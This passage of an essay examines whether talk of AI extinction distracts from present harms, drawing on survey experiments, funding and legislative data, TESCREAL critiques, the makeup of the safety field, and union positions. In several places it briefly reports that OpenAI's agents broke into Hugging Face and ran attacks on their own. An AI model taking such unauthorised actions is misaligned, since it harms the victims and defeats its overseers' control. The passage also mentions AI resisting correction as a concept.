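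Governments have done damage on a much larger scale. The Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and having a foreign nationality raised a family's risk score. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose it.

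The newest of these harms come from generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) draws on a major AI safety report that lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual imagery among the harms already happening. It also notes that nobody has good figures on how common or severe they are. The lack of figures supports the critics a little, since people tend to count what they care about, but victims of blackmail and sexual humiliation also have strong reasons not to report it.

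The Detroit and Dutch cases involved systems that were older and much narrower than a chatbot. A pause on training models larger than GPT-4 would not have affected either, so Kapoor and Narayanan were right about the limits of the letter's main demand. But a proposal that doesn't help with such harms distracts from them only if it takes the place of one that would.

### An experiment with headlines

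Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to look for a convenient result afterwards.

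The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

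Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
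| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, although the effect was weaker in Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question. If the distraction hypothesis were true of individuals, the other three rows should show clear falls. Five of the six numbers in those rows are rises, though only the 0.18 in Study 1 is statistically reliable.

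The fall of 0.42 is what the critics would predict, but it was not quite statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and 69 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce three or four false positives even if no effect is real. After the correction, the fall had a P value of 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

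The effect found in Study 2 did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The published figures imply that the Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect is still possible, but one as large as Study 2's is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the people in Study 2 were British, but Study 3 included no British people, so it can't rule out an effect confined to Britain.

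In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Since existential harms could include the death of everyone, these ratings suggest that some participants did not take the existential scenario very literally.

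Participants also read five headlines only once, so the experiments can't show what a year of alarming news does, or whether even the effects they found last until the following week. The researchers chose what participants read, but outside the experiment a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, which the reader then never sees. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget among applicants.

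In AlphaGalileo's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Narayanan called the study a nice paper and said he had been wrong about distraction, though the study wasn't the reason he changed his mind, since he had done so more than a year earlier.

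### Where the argument breaks

Even if tech executives benefit from talk of extinction, it doesn't follow that present harms lose attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill in the missing steps in the critics' argument. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

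- It increases hype and investment.
- Tech executives come to dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI does today. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

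Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, as they are in most debates about their industries, but tobacco and energy companies usually used that position to play down risks. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

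Their answer about companies is their weakest. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company will apologise for an embarrassing product whatever it tells legislators, so one apology is little evidence of how it tries to frame the debate.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise mainly because attention is not always zero-sum. A law that requires audits or makes developers liable can help with both kinds of harm. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might fund work to remove prejudice from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

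This reconstruction rightly puts the burden of proof on the critics, who had asserted the distraction hypothesis for years without testing it. But their lack of evidence for an effect doesn't show that there is none. To find out, we need to look at where the money, laws and press coverage went.

### Money, laws and news

The complaint about resources is older than the pause letter. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says the ethics side sees its rivals as better organised and better at recruiting college students and getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. Many researchers who had spent their careers on algorithmic harms struggled for attention and funding, and then watched members of the safety field gloat about their own press coverage. The safety side disputes that it has more resources.

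Erich Grunewald, whose work Swoboda and colleagues rely on, made the first systematic check in late 2023. He looked at what had happened since extinction became a major topic that spring. Grunewald worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the safety side.

Google searches for most of the AI ethics researchers and organisations he looked at were steady or rising, and the researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

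Grunewald also fitted a statistical model to the search data. Rising interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He called this weak evidence because the model left out other factors that could have affected both sets of searches.

His figures make a sudden collapse in support for the ethics field very unlikely, but they can't show that the field got as much support as it would have without the worry about extinction. ChatGPT increased interest in AI, so funding for ethics could have grown even if some money that would have gone to it went to safety instead.

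More recent evidence on funding is thin. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is critical of the extinction argument, cites a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute as a sign of how seriously institutions now take that argument. The paper dates the gift to 2024, when the press reported it, but the institute received the cryptocurrency in 2021, well before the pause letter. The sum is enormous by the standards of either field. But it is evidence of distraction only if the donor might otherwise have spent the money on addressing biased software or deepfakes, and nobody has shown that.

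There is better evidence about laws. American states had passed one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one with a large database of risks from the research literature. None of the committees addressed the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals, although 48 percent of the research papers did. If fear of rogue AI were driving state policy, it should have appeared in at least some of these reports.

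AI ethics researchers still have reason to be unhappy with the committees. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees discussed risks briefly and vaguely, and put more emphasis on benefits across sectors of the economy. Enthusiasm about AI is much more likely than fear of it to have drawn attention away from current harms in these reports.

The same is true in Washington. The Trump administration dismantled Biden's AI policies because it saw them as barriers to innovation, and then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. The moratorium, which its supporters wanted in order to speed up development, would have threatened state laws on discrimination and deepfakes.

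Press coverage doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. Allaham and colleagues collected 31,252 online articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the negative effects they described. Social, economic and environmental harms came up most, including in left-leaning American outlets. Right-leaning American outlets gave more space to criminals and others who misuse AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a broader study of news from 27 countries, found that existential risks were a "small but not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage.

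Counting articles gives a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a short item on page 14, so it may understate how prominent extinction was. Both studies also end long before Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Nobody has yet published a comparable count for that autumn, which would be a much harder test of the hypothesis than 2023 was.

### Who sets the agenda

The best reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that ministers, officials and funders decide what governments work on, not survey participants. A few hundred of these decision-makers have more influence over that than 10,800 members of the public. A legislature can neglect a harm that most voters worry about.

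Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues make this argument about international meetings in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024). Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the problems in them into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They argued that there was a "visibility gap" between this research and the most prominent efforts to govern AI, above all the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of rich democracies. In their view, both prioritised speculative catastrophes and defined safety too narrowly.

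The summit is good evidence for them. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to extinction or catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers replied that existing international processes and national laws could deal better with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues also defend the choice, comparing it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. That defence works only if others do deal with the remaining harms, and national laws failed for years to protect the people whom the Dutch tax authority accused of fraud.

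But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed research papers and did not measure how much time or money governments spent on each problem. They also found that researchers were studying present harms in great detail, so any gap was between researchers and a few high-level meetings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026) set the visibility gap against the Zurich experiments and treat the effect on agendas, funding and expertise as an open question.

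A clearer example of an institution narrowing its work came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The critics can cite this as a case of a public body, founded amid fears of catastrophe, setting aside one of their main concerns. But the institute also set up a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and the production of child abuse images, so it still addressed some present harms.

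Narayanan also considered the institutional version of the distraction hypothesis and thinks it has failed. He argues that since Biden's order, the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have mostly refused to work together. Rules on testing and disclosure partly support this, because an agency that can inspect a model for one danger can usually inspect it for others.

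One real trade-off could arise in Congress, which might pass a law on catastrophic risk only if it also overrides state laws. States have passed most of America's rules on present harms. Anthropic's leaked draft was aimed at state laws on frontier AI and would leave rules about deepfakes or biased hiring software alone, but a slightly broader clause could remove protections that people already use. An advocate who accepted such a clause to get a law on extinction risk would be giving up protections against present harms, as the ethics field fears.

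Whether that trade would be a mistake depends on how likely extinction is. Grunewald concluded that arguments about distraction are mostly unstated disagreements about the size of the risks, since people who agreed on that would rarely accuse each other of changing the subject. Hanna and Bender call the extinction scenarios imaginary, and if they are right, any attention to those scenarios is wasted.

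Price argues that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He suggests one in ten million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk that AI kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, even that probability amounts to 800 expected deaths. AI scientists' estimates of the risk are far higher.

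This is a convincing reason to spend something on preventing extinction, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget. That also depends on what the next million dollars would achieve. Detroit changed its arrest policy through a modest settlement, and the remedy was already known. Nobody knows how much money it would take to make a superintelligence safe, or whether a lack of money is the obstacle. A city council could therefore accept all of Price's argument and still deal with its police department's software first.

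## Is AI safety the ideology of a small, wealthy circle?

Arguments about priorities often depend on how likely people think extinction is. Some critics think the AI safety field's estimates are so high because they come from a small group of people who read the same authors, depend on the same donors and mostly talk to each other. The best-known version of this criticism uses the acronym TESCREAL.

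### Seven ideologies in one word

In 2024 Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the parrots paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they trace the goal to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials make up the acronym. Torres describes each ideology in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

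- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.
- **Extropianism:** the first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s, which valued "perpetual progress".
- **Singularitarianism:** technology will soon advance faster than people can follow, perhaps because AI improves itself.
- **Cosmism:** humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
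- **Rationalism:** a community that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to reason better. It has little to do with the older philosophical school of that name.
- **Effective altruism:** in Torres's account, what Rationalists produced when they turned to ethics.
- **Longtermism:** the far future matters so much that protecting it should be a top priority.

The case for treating these as one bundle is partly biographical. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the early Extropian movement, and Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian, gave AGI its name. Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven as a "TESCREAList", a definition that includes Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

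Longtermists count future lives when they calculate the value of preventing extinction. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital people in computer simulations. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth 10⁴⁰ future lives, far more than the number of people now alive. Torres fears that people who reason this way could justify almost any harm to the living.

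The link to eugenics starts with Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which people would try to improve humanity through technology and individual choice instead of by controlling who has children. They argue that the old prejudices survived. Torres cites a passage in which Bostrom lists, among risks to humanity's future, the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children. Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom had sent to an Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Torres considers the apology inadequate.

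*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, argues that the current movement to build AGI produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the movement avoid accountability.

The history is real, but it supports only part of this critique. Huxley's career shows where transhumanism came from, and the email shows that at least one influential member wrote something racist. Neither shows that a typical safety researcher today shares these attitudes. Linking eugenics to voluntary enhancement also depends on a broad definition of eugenics, because the worst crimes of 20th-century eugenics involved coercion. And people can fear that AI will kill people without believing that some people are superior to others.

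### Do optimists and pessimists want the same future?

Torres says that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, who seem to be enemies, share a dream of abundance, immortality and space colonies, which AGI will either deliver or destroy. In Torres's view, they disagree about the odds of disaster. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delaying it will cost lives. Ethan Zuckerman, who uses the label critically in Prospect, likewise treats both camps as sincere.

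Ozy Brennan, the label's most thorough critic, concedes much of this. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan agrees that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

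But Republicans and Democrats don't have one ideology, and Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as though they held the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever. Globaia's guide to the paper includes a similar caveat, that people associated with these ideologies don't all believe everything in them. The caveat makes the claim more accurate but less useful for predicting what any particular person thinks.

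In a small test, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a 2025 statement by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen's 2023 manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. MIRI focuses on survival and calls for international controls. Andreessen focuses on growth and treats regulation and stagnation as the enemy. All three, including DAIR, assume that AI could transform society, so that belief can't be what makes somebody a TESCREAList.

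Three texts are a small sample, and an organisation lobbying governments has reasons not to mention space colonies. Elsewhere, when someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI, he replied that there should be enough survivors to rebuild, because then there is "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The shared picture seems to describe some of the founders well, but the people who joined later much less well.

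Brennan also argues that philosophy hardly matters to the dispute, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, longtermist or not. Brennan is right that the case for concern doesn't depend on longtermism. Huw Price's argument for taking even tiny risks of extinction seriously, for example, works if one counts only people alive today. But philosophy did affect who started worrying early. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, says his colleagues took up AI safety about ten years ago because they saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

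Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which they can test properly, instead of AGI. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Gebru and Torres are much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on whether to build AGI.

### Karpf's closed subculture

David Karpf made a simpler version of the charge two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Karpf thinks the insiders mean what they say. But he says "practically the entire AI safety community" belongs to the Rationalist community, whose members depend on the same network for their careers, fortunes and romances. He jokes that Rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood. In his view, these people have talked one another into extreme conclusions, so nobody should treat them as impartial experts.

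Karpf adds that Rationalists consider themselves more gifted than everyone else and therefore want the industry to regulate itself, or at least to write the rules that governments adopt. He is mostly wrong here. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly control the technology. Coxon said that private companies should not make such decisions alone, and in their July letter, the lab employees asked the US government for help. Anthropic's leaked bill fits his description better, but safety advocates were among its angriest critics.

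He may still be right that the community is closed. That depends on who pays for the work, who does it and whom they work with.

### Whose money is it?

Around 70 percent of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes through one organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave about $400 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, moved about $60 million, and the other specialist funders together gave less than $100 million. These figures are rough, include some double counting, and leave out spending by governments and the labs.

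Coefficient's money in turn comes mainly from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. They have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Berger for Semafor. Much of that money went to global health and animal welfare, which counts against the claim that longtermists neglect those alive today.

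Individual organisations can depend on a single donor too. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* reported in 2023 that the Musk Foundation had contributed €3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's €4 million budget for 2021. That budget evidently excluded a far larger gift of cryptocurrency that the institute received that year from another single donor, Vitalik Buterin.

The concentration of funding matters most when the field investigates a lab. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. The money came from Facebook shares, which gave Redwood some independence from OpenAI. Berger says the organisation wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

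The next wave of donations will come from part-owners of the labs. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would together have about $370 billion to give away. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to $37 billion a year, though most of it will probably go to causes other than AI safety. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking on AI companies falls too. Donors would also lose money if the groups they fund persuaded governments to restrict the labs.

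Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", that effective altruism has "a lot of baggage", and that many of his staff come from outside the movement. But a researcher whose conclusions displease Coefficient has few other places to apply for funding. This can affect which questions people choose even if Berger has never punished anyone.

### Who does the research?

AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on it full time, up from 400 in 2022. By its figures, roughly 600 of them did technical research, and only about one in seven of those researchers worked at Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) or OpenAI (15).

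The labs' share is probably higher. The estimates come from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and commenters objected that the lab figures were too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted 373 people working on safety at four labs. Using that number raises the labs' share to about 40 percent, although her count is from a later year and may cover a wider range of jobs.

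People also move between the two sides. Labs provide mentors for the training programmes that bring newcomers into the field, and outside groups recruit former lab staff. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Some joined Anthropic, so the departures suggest disagreement with OpenAI more than with building AI.

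Even so, "practically the entire" community can't belong to a single subculture if the headcount is roughly right. The count includes 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office, and 15 at the AI Now Institute, whose Sarah Myers West called the 2023 pause letter a distraction.

The clearest evidence of separation between AI safety and AI ethics research comes from academic publishing. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers who worked on only one of the two subjects, 83.1 percent of co-authorships were within the same camp, compared with about 50 percent expected from random pairing.

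Roytburg and Miller also say that the links between the camps are fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration would appear however the authors were labelled.

The two camps do seem to keep apart, but many researchers belong to neither. Of the authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent mixed safety and ethics in their work. The study also counts anyone who publishes on how to stop chatbots giving dangerous answers as a safety author, whatever they think about extinction. It measured co-authorship, not citations, so the camps may read each other more than they collaborate.

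### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Concern about AI risk extends beyond one subculture to many other AI researchers. In a survey of thousands of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, is part of the safety field, but most of the people who answered are not. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Lina Khan share the concern and also built their careers outside the field.

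People in AI safety have a theory that the researchers who remain unconvinced haven't learned the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Many respondents didn't know the field's vocabulary. About 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to resist correction. People who knew the terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

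The overall relationship was weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The sample also included around ten safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very worried, and they alone could have produced much of the correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it.

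Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, then asked about the nine statements again. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants liked Russell's text best, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

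Field takes this as a sign that experts have settled worldviews. But only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It doesn't support the theory that sceptics would change their minds if they read more, but it is too small to refute it.

Although 43 percent of the survey's respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

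### When does it matter where a belief came from?

An idea's origin can't show that the idea is false. Field's correlations use a formula named after Karl Pearson, a statistician and committed eugenicist, but his eugenics doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. Likewise, Huxley's politics don't affect whether training gives an AI the goals its developers intended.

How experts reached their view matters when people cite the number who agree. A hundred researchers who separately reach the same estimate provide much more evidence than a hundred who learned it from the same book. If *n* people make equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. With a hundred people and a correlation of 0.5, the average is only as informative as about two independent estimates.

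Nobody has measured how correlated friends' errors are in their p(doom) estimates, but friends who share an employer, a donor and a reading list probably share some mistakes. When several safety leads at Anthropic say they are frightened, a reader shouldn't count their statements as independent evidence.

Surveys of the field may also miss dissent, because a young researcher who decides that extinction is very unlikely will probably leave. Those who stay would give high estimates of the risk even if the arguments were poor. Rewards can make this worse. Torres cites a former effective altruist's account in Vox of a scoring system that the movement's leaders tested. It gave members points for working on longtermist causes such as AGI safety and deducted points for working on poverty or climate change.

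The same reasoning applies to the critics. A scholar who came to think that rogue AI was the main danger might not stay long at an institute devoted to present harms, and critics who all cite the "Stochastic Parrots" paper aren't independent of one another either. The editors of the First Monday issue, interviewed about it in Hendrix (2024), make a similar complaint about computer science as a whole, where they think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say.

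The best remedy is to rely less on estimates and more on evidence that outsiders can check. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that is true regardless of how closely connected the people who had predicted such behaviour were.

### Did safety advocates build the labs they fear?

Critics also say the safety field helped create the danger it warns about. There is good evidence that it helped found the labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped start the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. In 2022, companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's most famous donor and later imprisoned for fraud, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more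 to speed up AGI than anybody else, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find money.

Altman enjoys teasing Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky never wanted this result. The donors could also reply that they wanted some labs run by people who took the danger seriously, since Google and Meta were building large AI research groups anyway. We can't test whether they were right. But Anthropic now uses the same argument to justify staying at the front of the race, and the earlier attempts to put careful people in charge produced more competitors.

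In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by telling everyone that AGI was close. He says this gave the labs free advertising and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He suggests it also partly explains why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

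Marcus gives no evidence to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, which had persuaded millions of people that AI mattered before most of them had heard of Yudkowsky. He also relies on the claim that the warnings were badly exaggerated. He quotes a draft from summer 2025 in which he could hardly find a field where language models acted without human help, but a year later agents were running attacks on their own.

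His argument works even without that claim, because an accurate warning can also start a race. A general who hears that a technology might be powerful enough to end the world may well want it first. If Marcus is right about the hype, the safety field helped to inflate an industry, but the charge is much more serious if the field is right about the danger, because it then helped to bring that danger closer.

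## Why do unions put jobs and workplace control first?

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, represents nearly 15 million workers. Its leaders describe AI in terms as alarming as those safety researchers use, but they mostly fear that employers will use it to replace, watch and fire people.

### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a list of eight principles published in October, is the federation's fullest statement on the subject. The first principle is that employers should negotiate with workers over new technology. If workers lose their jobs to AI, the federation wants them to get advance notice, income support and retraining. It also wants a human to review automated decisions about hiring, pay, schedules and discipline, and workers to be free to override AI where lives are at stake. Other principles cover artists' consent to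 training on their work, union involvement in publicly funded research, and legal liability for systems that harm people.

Beyond the workplace, the principles cover discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, but not extinction or loss of human control. The federation writes that globalisation and earlier automation "left working families and their communities to bear the cost". Its president, Liz Shuler, made the same point in a June 2026 interview for Brady's *Can unions power the AI economy?* (2026): "I don't think we can point to one industrial transition that's gone well."

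With little happening in Congress, the federation has concentrated on the states. Its biggest success came in California on 30 September 2026, the last day for Governor Newsom to act on the year's bills. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had told Newsom nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that they won on seven. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the new laws bar employers from using AI to discipline or fire someone without human oversight and corroborating data, from using AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and from using software that infers workers' emotions. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the first of these rules the year before.

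Unlike SB 53, these laws apply no matter how powerful the AI is. The rule on firing covers a crude scoring program as well as the newest model.

Shuler argued for immediate action in a speech in Washington on 28 April 2026. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* quotes her calling unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) quotes her saying, "It is a right now issue." She also said that unions were "anti-greed", not "anti-technology".

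### Two meanings of "existential"

In 2026 Shuler and several state labour leaders held a press conference in Sacramento on the "existential risks that AI poses to workers". The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes these risks as lost or worse jobs, threats to safety and privacy, and violations of civil and labour rights. "Existential" here refers to the end of a livelihood. For a 55-year-old lorry driver, the end of lorry driving would be a personal catastrophe even if humanity flourished.

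The federation also uses "AI safety" to mean rules on issues like surveillance and automated firing. A politician who promises "AI safety" to both a union and a researcher at Redwood may therefore be promising them different laws.

Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation, has used "existential" more broadly. When the AFL-CIO launched its principles, she said, "Unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." She didn't describe how humanity might end, and went on to discuss companies that harm workers without being accountable. The remark is weak evidence that she expects extinction, but she evidently saw no need to choose between the danger to workers and the danger to humanity.

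Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), came closer to warning that humans could lose control to AI. At an event with Bernie Sanders in April 2026, she asked Congress to ensure that humans, rather than robots or chatbots, stay "in charge of society", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*.

### Drivers, actors, teachers and electricians

Unions differ according to what AI could do to their members. The Teamsters, who represent 1.3 million workers, including many drivers, have most to fear from self-driving vehicles. They and their allies twice got a bill through California's legislature that would have required a human driver in self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it both times (Mills Rodrigo, 2025, *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*). The union's president, Sean O'Brien, wants a federal rule requiring a safety driver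 in every robotaxi. Such rules protect both jobs and road users, but those two aims will conflict if automated trucks become safer than human drivers.

Actors and writers have relied on contracts instead. After their strikes in 2023, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers, and the Writers Guild won limits on how studios use AI with scripts. In May 2026, SAG-AFTRA reached another tentative deal without striking. The studios agreed not to use AI-generated "synthetic characters" unless these "bring unique value to a production", according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. A producer could argue that almost any character brings unique value, so the clause may protect actors less than it seems.

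Contracts suit actors because a studio that wants to use a famous actor's face needs that actor's consent. A trucking company that buys driverless trucks needs nothing from its former drivers, which helps explain why the Teamsters turned to the legislature.

Teachers' unions have been more welcoming of AI. The National Education Association published a report on how AI could improve learning if schools used it fairly. The AFT went further and accepted $23 million over five years from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The money gives critics a reason to question the AFT's independence, though Weingarten still attacks the industry in public.

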